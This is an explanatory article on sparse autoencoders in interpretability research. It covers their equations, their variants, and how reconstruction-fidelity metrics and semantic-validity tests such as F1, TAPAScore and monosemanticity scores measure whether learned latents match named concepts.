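# Sparse autoencoders and concept tokens: reconstruction fidelity against semantic validity

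## What a sparse autoencoder is and what people want from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a long vector of numbers that the larger network computes partway through its work, rewrites it as a short list of active units, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one thing a person could recognise, such as Arabic script or legal language. SAEs come from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places SAEs within mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Work on SAEs for language models grew quickly from 2023, and by June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained one with 16 million units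 on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a pioneering paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write that a good decomposition would let people work out what each unit contributed to an output, watch a network for a particular unit's activity, or change the network's behaviour predictably by turning a unit up or down. In a summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic connected these uses to safety and said it hoped to monitor and steer models from the inside. These uses depend on knowing what a unit means, but training optimizes only for a rebuilt vector close to the original and few active units. An SAE can do well on both and still contain units that match nothing anyone can name, so several groups have tied some of the units to labelled concepts from the start.

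### Activations, mixed neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a vision model, an activation may correspond to a patch of the image or to the whole image. Much SAE work uses the residual stream, the shared vector to which each layer adds its output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this vector has 512 entries.

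Where a layer applies a non-linear function to each entry separately, each entry is called a neuron, and neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many seemed to respond to a mix of things. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

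One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more than n features if it gives each one its own direction instead of its own neuron. The features then interfere with one another, since one active feature makes others look slightly active too, but the interference stays low as long as most features are absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80%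 of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues still call superposition "a hypothesis, not an established fact", and neurons can respond to a mix of features without it.

If the hypothesis is right, the thing to search for is a set of directions, and here the vocabulary gets slippery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for any single number in a layer's output. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions and declined to commit themselves to any. It is safer to keep three words apart:

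- A *true feature* is a direction that the network itself uses to carry one piece of information. In synthetic data the experimenter knows the true features, having put them there. In a real model they are hypothetical.
- A *latent* is one entry of the SAE's code, together with the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. Many papers call it a learned feature.
- A *concept* is a property that a person can name and judge present or absent in an input.

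Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use one symbol for the network's unknown features and another for the directions the SAE learns. They want every feature to have a close match among the learned directions. But SAE latents, the network's true features and human concepts need not correspond. A latent may not lie near any true feature. A true feature may not match any concept that people have a word for. For example, Elhage and colleagues imagine the protein-folding system AlphaFold relying on a chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand. A concept that is clear to people may also have no single direction in the network.

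### The equations, and one pass by hand

Write x for an activation with n entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias b, and applies a non-linear function σ that sets many of the results to zero:

z = σ(Ex + b)

The vector z is the code. It has m entries, one per latent, and m is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, which they trained on 8 billion activations. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

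x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, the matching entry of z sets how much of that direction to add, and c is another bias. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the entries of z, which are never negative, multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. Raising λ shortens the lists but makes the reconstructions worse.

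Without the penalty, two latents per entry of x, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy any activation exactly without explaining anything about it. The penalty is meant to limit the number of active latents, whose average per input is called the L0. Slightly changing an active entry of z doesn't change this count, so the count provides no useful gradient for training, and the penalty uses the sum of the entries of z instead. Shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of D to match would lower this sum without changing the output, so most SAEs of this kind hold the columns of D at length one.

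This example is small enough to work by hand. The activation has two entries, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the SAE has three latents with directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0, −1). Suppose the network produced x by writing a single true feature along d₁ at strength 2. Both neurons are active although only one feature is present, which is the mixing problem. The encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Every latent has a bias of −0.5, c = 0, λ = 0.1, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

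| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare x with each direction | 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6; 1 × 1.2; −1 × 1.6 | (2.0, 1.2, −1.6) |
| Add the bias | subtract 0.5 from each | (1.5, 0.7, −2.1) |
| Apply ReLU | negative values become 0 | z = (1.5, 0.7, 0) |
| Decode | 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.7 × (1, 0) | x̂ = (1.6, 1.2) |
| Squared error | (1.2 − 1.6)² + (1.6 − 1.2)² | 0.32 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.7) | 0.22 |
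| Loss | 0.32 + 0.22 | 0.54 |

Latent 1 is correctly on, but at 1.5 instead of 2. Latent 2 is also on, though its feature is absent, because its direction overlaps with d₁. A bias of −1.2 would switch latent 2 off, but it would also cut latent 1 to 0.8 and raise the loss to 1.52. Training adjusts all the weights at once and would find a better solution than either of these, so we can't generalize from these numbers to all SAEs. But the trade-off is real, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes it in SAEs with ReLU, where lowering the bias to remove false positives makes the SAE underestimate the features that are present.

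### Other ways to make the code sparse

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU version, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets any value below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, with no bias and a threshold of 1.5, the code becomes (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Training penalises the number of active latents directly. Because that number changes in steps, it has no useful gradient, so training approximates one with a straight-through estimator.

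TopK, the version that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes the number of active latents. With k = 1, it would also give (2, 0, 0).

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs, so k is only the average number of active latents per input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that their SAE used a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the code for an input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

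Matryoshka SAEs address how latents are organised more than how many there are. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions, so early latents have to be useful for many inputs, while later ones can specialise.

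### Two jobs, one loss

The versions differ in how they arrive at a short code, but none of them changes what training measures. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people should be able to describe when each latent is active, they should be able to describe its effect on the rest of the network in a way that fits the first description, and the latents together should account for a good part of what the layer does. Of these, the loss has a term only for the third, which is about rebuilding activations. The first two are about naming what the activations contain, and the calculation above would have come out the same whatever latent 1 was about. After training, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and proposes a description.

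*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states the method's premise that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will make the learned directions line up with the true features and correspond to meaningful concepts. The sparsity penalty is meant to encourage this indirectly, since it depends only on how many latents are active and how strongly. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent while revealing no structure. Nobody trains such an SAE, but the example shows that the best possible score on both reconstruction and sparsity is compatible with learning nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them, so they relied on a mixture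 of reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, toy models with known answers, and reading the latents themselves.

### Starting from the concept

When researchers know the concept in advance, they can look for it more directly, for example with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes activations as its input. The experimenter collects examples, labels each one for the concept, records the activations, and fits a weight vector w so that w·x is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The property can be as mundane as the number of lines in a piece of code, an example from *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early use of the method, compared the layers of a network and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.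 Since w is a direction in the same space as the columns of D, researchers can compare a probe with a latent directly. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the labels into the classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the model first predicts concepts that people have specified, then bases its final answer only on those predictions. An image model might predict "red" and "dog" from the pixels, then use those predictions to produce its answer. A person can correct a wrong concept while the model is in use and see whether the answer changes, which *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) counts as a core advantage of the approach. If the raw input also feeds the answer through a side channel, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation,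 because the same information may still reach the answer through that channel.

Both methods find only concepts that someone has thought to label. Peng and colleagues stress that an SAE instead learns its concepts during training, so the researcher need not know beforehand which ones will matter. They argue that SAEs are strongest at discovery, and that the disappointing results mostly come from tasks where the concept is already known. They review one evaluation on 113 detection tasks, in which classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations.

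Concept tokens are an attempt to get both reconstruction fidelity and semantic validity from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A concept token is a latent, or a small group of latents, that is tied to one named concept by training with labels. Free tokens are trained without labels and learn whatever the concept tokens leave out. "Token" usually means a piece of text, but a concept token is part of the SAE's code. For example, a concept token for "city" might be active when a language model reads the text token "Paris", and it could be active again at "Lima" or "Oslo". In a vision model, there may be no text at all. AlignSAE, a design for language models, calls the same thing a "concept slot", which is harder to misread.

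## What reconstruction scores measure

Researchers judge an SAE's reconstructions in three main ways, whether or not some of its latents are concept tokens. Squared error and explained variance compare the rebuilt activation with the original. For the third measure, researchers put the rebuilt activation into the language model and record how much worse the model's predictions become.

### Error, variance and loss

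Squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the first term of the training loss, averaged here over activations that the SAE did not train on. It depends on scale: doubling every activation and every reconstruction quadruples it, so a figure like the 0.32 in the worked example means little on its own. Explained variance corrects for this by comparing the SAE with a trivial reconstruction that outputs the average activation, x̄, for every input:

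explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, or 100%, and the trivial one scores 0. Some papers instead report the ratio itself, called the "fraction of variance unexplained".

For the third measure, researchers run the language model on text, replace the activation at one layer with x̂, and run the remaining layers as usual. They compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An increase of 0.1 in the loss means that p typically falls by about 10%.

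Many papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", a common test according to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). It compares the SAE with an ablation, such as setting the activation to zero. The percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because an ablation may severely damage the model's predictions. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 12 with the activation set to zero and 3 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 90% of the loss, but the correct token now typically gets only about 37% of its former probability.

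The loss also depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next, so it does not change if only the probabilities of the other tokens shift. KL divergence would detect such a shift because it compares the full sets of probabilities before and after. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, fine-tunes a few of its SAEs on a weighted mix of squared error and KL divergence to get latents that matter for the model's predictions as well as for rebuilding activations.

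### When the scores disagree

Squared error counts an error of a given length the same in every direction, but the rest of the network may respond strongly to one direction and not at all to another. For example, an activation might have two independent components, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers might use only the second. An SAE that copies the first perfectly and drops the second would then explain 99% of the variance but remove everything the later layers use.

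Real activations can be even more lopsided. Language models produce "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put 70–99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside that direction. Their SAEs failed to explain 33% of this remainder, but that was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the explained variance was still 99.96%.

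Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, then added it back to the reconstruction because the model uses it to control where attention goes. In models where the direction dominates, the new SAEs damaged predictions up to 44% less with the same number of active latents.

How badly this affects published scores depends on preprocessing. Delisle and Tan measured one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 in the original activation space and found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall fraction. After they applied the normalisation that OpenAI used in training, the two were almost equal. Explained variances from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both groups scaled their activations the same way.

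An SAE can also explain less variance yet better preserve the model's predictions. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. For each layer after the first, they used a linear map to predict the activation from that of the previous selected layer, and trained the SAE only on what the map missed. These SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance, depending on k, against 82.3–90.2% for ordinary ones. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions and gave every SAE a clean activation as input, the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every k. When later SAEs instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, which is closer to how people would use several SAEs together, ordinary SAEs did better at very low k and the new ones did better at k = 160 and 320.

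### The sparsity-fidelity curve

A reconstruction score is hard to interpret without the number of active latents, because almost any SAE reconstructs better with more of them. Researchers therefore train several SAEs on the same activations, with the same total number of latents but different sparsity settings, and plot each SAE's fidelity against its L0, the average number of active latents per token. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, it gives better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. If the vertical axis shows loss increase instead, the lower curve is better.

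Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, give enough figures to draw two such curves. They trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of image models, with and without an extra penalty on the latents that the TopK rule discards. They also gave each SAE a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another. These are their results for a vision transformer on the ImageNet dataset:

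| k | Explained variance, plain TopK | Monosemanticity, plain TopK | Explained variance, with penalty | Monosemanticity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.780 | 0.474 |
| 64 | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.810 | 0.309 |
| 128 | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.839 | 0.193 |

Raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 64 adds about three percentage points of explained variance, but gaining the next three points requires another 64 latents. Monosemanticity scores fall as k rises. The two methods' reconstruction curves almost coincide, so anyone choosing by reconstruction alone would call the methods equal, although their monosemanticity scores differ at every k. The differences were large for this network. In CLIP, another image model, monosemanticity for plain TopK fell only from 0.498 to 0.424 as k rose.

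The same problem appears in language models. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and picked out the 50 latents whose removal hurt predictions most. On average, only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. Adding a penalty on the size of the latents' values raised that to 94.9%, but L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so the two kinds of SAE would be almost indistinguishable on a plot of reconstruction error against L0.

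*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for a large release of JumpReLU SAEs trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the SAEs cover the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers at every layer. They have 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0s of 80 or 160, so each curve has only two points, each averaged over all layers. The paper shows the scores in graphs without exact values. Doubling L0 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the model's loss closer to normal.

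The first of those results may only reflect where the L0 range starts. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that gains in explained variance shrink as L0 rises from 40 to 80 to 160, so a curve that begins at 80 may already have passed its steepest part. The right range also depends on the layer. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, deeper layers usually needed a larger L0 to reach the same explained variance.

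Averaging over layers also hides differences in how well SAEs preserve a model's predictions. In the residual stream and MLP outputs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that SAEs preserved predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2–4, and gradually better after that, while explained variance stayed substantial throughout. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two scores ranked the sublayers differently. Explained variance was high for SAEs on attention outputs and notably lower for those on MLP outputs in the middle layers, but the MLP SAEs generally preserved predictions better. He and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that errors in attention outputs do more harm because attention handles the relations between tokens.

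Despite these problems, researchers rely heavily on reconstruction scores, partly because the scores are precise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked a standard set of SAE metrics through training and found that none separated different SAEs as cleanly or as steadily as squared error. Many of the alternatives were so noisy that changing the random seed changed which of four similar SAEs scored best. But squared error can settle long before the latents do. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* examines a small transformer in which reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, while the match between latents from different training runs kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs.

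### A concept too rare to affect the score

An average over inputs gives very little weight to anything rare. Suppose that about 20 true features are active on each input, each of size 1 and roughly perpendicular to the others. The squared length of an activation, or its energy, is then about 20. A concept present once in 10,000 inputs adds 1 to the energy when it is there and nothing otherwise, which averages out to 0.0001. Its share of the total is:

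0.0001 / 20 = 0.000005 = 0.0005%

If an SAE that explains 90% of the variance lost this concept completely, its score would fall to 89.9995%. (Variance and energy are nearly equal here, provided each feature is absent most of the time.) The 10% that the SAE leaves unexplained has as much energy as 20,000 such concepts. Losing the concept removes 5% of the energy on inputs where it appears, but those inputs are too rare to affect the average much.

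Training uses the same average. A latent devoted to the rare concept can lower the average squared error by at most 0.0001. A latent that reduces the error by 0.001 on half of all inputs lowers the average by 0.0005, five times as much, even if it represents no concept anyone could name. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues cite evidence from real models that whether an SAE learns a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depends predictably on how often it occurs in the text.

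The model's loss can also hide the omission of a rare concept, because it is an average too. If omitting the concept raised the loss by 1 on the one token in 10,000 where it mattered, the average would rise by 0.0001. A very strongly represented concept would be easier to notice, since energy grows with the square of its size, but even at three times the normal size it would account for less than 0.005% of the total. This matters for monitoring a model for rare but dangerous behaviour. The direct check is to measure the error only on inputs that contain the concept, which requires knowing the concept in advance.

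### What is in the leftover error

The size of a reconstruction error also doesn't identify what is missing. Engels and colleagues recount a 2024 result in which replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This made it seem that SAEs might be systematically missing something the network relied on.

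Later work weakened that reading. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the completely random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The effect disappeared against this baseline. A completely random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly misses the directions in which real activations vary, and the network may be fairly insensitive to it. The original result was probably due more to random noise being harmless than to SAEs being especially harmful. Still, it clearly shows that two errors with the same squared length can affect predictions differently.

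Engels and colleagues studied what SAE reconstruction error consists of by trying to predict each error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear map. They tested hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and called the part of the error that the map could not predict nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. This is more than one would expect if the errors were just noise, and it suggests that SAEs consistently miss certain parts of the activation space.

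With L0 fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the number of latents increased, which fits the idea that it contains true features the smaller SAEs had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different widths, though it fell when L0 rose. In other layers, it also fell slightly with width. Engels and colleagues call all the unexplained variance "dark matter", but the nonlinear part is more worrying because wider SAEs may never remove it, although that prediction extends a trend beyond the SAEs they tested.

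They also tested whether nonlinear error consists of features that a bigger SAE would learn. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These modest gaps suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features of the kind SAEs can learn. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate procedure reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

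Massive activations probably do not explain this. Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the SAE releases that Engels and colleagues had studied, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was only 2–5% higher than the overall figure. In their own SAEs, removing the dominant direction cut the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested.

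## What it means for a learned feature to be semantically valid

Semantic validity is the degree to which a latent stands for the concept in its label, and there is more than one way to stand for a concept. A researcher who says that a latent in an image model's SAE means "dog" could be making any of five claims:

- *Recall*: the latent fires (has a value above zero) when the image contains a dog.
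- *Precision*: it fires only when the image contains a dog.
- *Coherence*: the images that activate it resemble one another.
- *Steerability*: raising or lowering it changes the model's output as adding or removing a dog would.
- *Use*: the network itself relies on this direction to represent dogs.

Suppose the latent also fires on leashes. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a dog and 20 show a leash without a dog, and the latent fires on exactly those 120. Its recall for dogs is 100% and its precision is 100/120, or 83%. The harmonic mean of the two, called the F1 score, is 0.91. If dogs activate the latent more strongly than leashes do, someone who looks only at the ten strongest activations will see ten dogs and may miss the leashes.

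### Concepts as sets of data points

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a formal version of the claims about recall and precision. They treat a concept as the set C of data points that have the property, and a latent as the set N of data points that activate it. For a group of latents, N is the set of points that activate all of them at once. They then define three levels of learning:

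- *Detection*: N contains all of C, except perhaps a part with probability zero.
- *Separation*: N contains all of C and no other point in the data.
- *Approximation*: N and C differ by at most ε, where the researcher measures the difference over the whole activation space, including regions where there is no data.

The dog latent detects dogs but does not separate them from leashes. Detection is a weak condition, since a latent that fires on every photograph also detects dogs. Separation requires perfect recall and precision, but only on the data tested. A latent could separate the dogs in these 1,000 photographs and still fire on wolves, if none of the photographs shows a wolf.

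In an SAE with ReLU, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a single latent can separate dogs only if some flat boundary has every dog on one side and everything else on the other. Zhang and colleagues state this condition using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and every line segment between two points in the region. One latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's data does not meet the closed convex hull of the remaining data.

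A group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept better than a single latent can, because each one can exclude a different set of unwanted points. In a two-dimensional artificial dataset, one latent reached an F1 of 0.405 on a concept surrounded by others, while seven together reached 0.887. But the region where all the latents in a group fire is always convex, so if a leash photograph lies between two dog photographs in activation space, no group of ReLU latents can fire on both dogs and exclude the leash. TopK latents don't have this limit. Whether one fires depends on the activations of the others, which can give them regions of other shapes.

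The same paper tests 36 SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B language model on a concept with an exact definition, the first letter of a token. For each letter, the test uses the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seems to mean something like "b near the start". A rule describing such a latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary, so a label can pass a normal held-out test and still be wrong about much of what the latent does.

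The latent that best matches a concept may be better described by a different concept. In artificial data with overlapping concepts, Zhang and colleagues chose the best latents for each concept and then looked for the concept that best described those latents. When a concept's latents also covered the whole of another concept, the second search returned a concept other than the original 83% of the time with ReLU and 80% with TopK.

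### Human annotations and edited images

Measuring recall and precision on real photographs requires people to record what each photograph contains. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two annotated collections: CUB, with 312 bird attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, with 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched up to three latents to each attribute.

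The matching is greedy. It starts with the latent that best fits the annotations, sets aside the images that latent accounts for, and looks for another to cover the rest. It stops at three latents, or earlier if F1 no longer improves. The attribute counts as detected if any chosen latent fires, whereas Zhang and colleagues require all of them to fire. A large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

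A latent with a high F1 for "dog" may still be detecting leashes. If every dog in the collection wore a leash and every leash had a dog on it, a dog latent and a leash latent would get identical scores. Klotz and colleagues found a real case in a latent that best matched "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball.

To separate such cases, they used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, with instructions to leave everything else alone. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images covering 43 attributes and 2,534 pairs of scenes covering 79 kinds of object. For each pair, the matched latents score +1 if they go from off to on, −1 if they go from on to off, and 0 if nothing changes. The final score is:

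TAPAScore = (average change when the attribute is added) − (average change when it is removed)

The scenes involve only removals, so the maximum score is 1. Suppose that 60 of the 100 dogs in the example are on leashes. If the generator removes every dog and leaves the leashes, the dog latent switches off in only 40 photographs, so it scores 0.4 despite its F1 of 0.91.

An SAE's match with annotations and its TAPAScore can move in opposite directions. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird images, the match with annotations mostly improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs for COCO scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero when up to three latents could represent an object. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries for this reason. Linear probes matched the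 annotations much better than any type of SAE did, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate.

Annotations have their own errors. One group of latents responded to orange feathers but scored low because the annotators had recorded orange on the upper and lower parts of the bird as separate attributes. A concept that nobody annotated cannot be scored. The edits are imperfect too. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but the rate for birds is high for an edit that should change only one attribute.

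Their method also ignores how strongly a latent fires. If the dog latent had values near 5 for dogs and near 1 for leashes, a threshold of 3 would remove all its mistakes. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) account for firing strength by estimating the distribution of a latent's values for each concept. They then measure how far apart the distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. For news topics in Gemma-2-2B, the average distance was 0.366 for the model's own neurons, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. A high score means that the latent's values differ between topics, but it doesn't show which topic, if any, would be a good label.

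### Monosemanticity scores

Coherence is easier to measure because it needs no annotations. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the monosemanticity score (MS), which is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, write it as:

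MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢ aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the latent's value on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j according to a separate image model. The sums run over pairs of images.

Suppose that any two dog photographs have a similarity of 0.7, as do any two leash photographs, while a dog photograph and a leash photograph have a similarity of 0.3. If the dog latent fires equally strongly on all 120 photographs, its MS is about 0.59. A latent that fired only on dogs would score 0.7, so including the leashes lowers the score. But a latent that fired only on leashes would also score 0.7, even if its label were "dog", because MS measures how similar the images are to one another and doesn't use the label.

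Pach and colleagues checked MS against human judgement with 1,000 questions. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two units, and three people chose the set that looked more similar and focused on one thing. The majority agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. These results support MS as a measure of resemblance, because the question asked people to judge resemblance.

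In the same study, the best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE, while the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. Part of this gap probably comes from how MS is calculated. An ordinary neuron has a nonzero value on nearly every image, and rescaling turns almost all of these values into positive weights. Its MS will therefore be close to the average similarity of random images, even if its top images are all dogs. By contrast, a latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores near 1.

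MS was generally higher with fewer active latents, as Jacquier and colleagues also found. But fidelity was much lower with only one active latent per image, when the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for 20 and 74.9% for 50.

MS also penalises broad concepts. Photographs of animals vary more than photographs of poodles, so a perfect "animal" latent will score lower than a perfect "poodle" latent. Grandien and colleagues therefore treat a low MS as a sign that a concept is more abstract. That is reasonable for arranging latents in a hierarchy, but a low score alone doesn't show whether a latent represents a broad concept or several unrelated ones.

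MS also depends on which image model is used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. The same SAEs consistently got their highest MS with CLIP and their lowest with DINOv3.

Their alternative, the Tversky monosemanticity score, needs no outside model. It represents each image by its set of active latents, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its average value on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of active latents they share divided by the number active on at least one of them. If two images have 32 active latents each and share 8, their similarity is 8/56, or 0.14. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

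The two scores largely agreed for SAEs trained on DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, they ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The Tversky score solves the problem with outside models, but shared context could more easily inflate it. Photographs of dogs and of leashes may both activate latents for pavements, parks and people's legs, which would make them look similar. Duplicate latents that always activate together would also raise the score.

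Filus and Pokuciński tested whether either score predicts the effect of deleting latents. They trained a linear probe on each SAE's code to recognise 100 kinds of image, then removed the latents that mattered most for one kind. For CLIP, the accuracy lost after removing four latents correlated at 0.86 with the SAE's average Tversky score and 0.65 with its average MS. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 for Tversky and 0.89 for MS. Since the deletions affected a separate probe, the results give little evidence about what CLIP or DINOv3 would do without those latents.

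### Automated explanation scores

Automated explanation scores do test the label. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. A language model writes a label describing a latent, then uses that label to predict which held-out passages will activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

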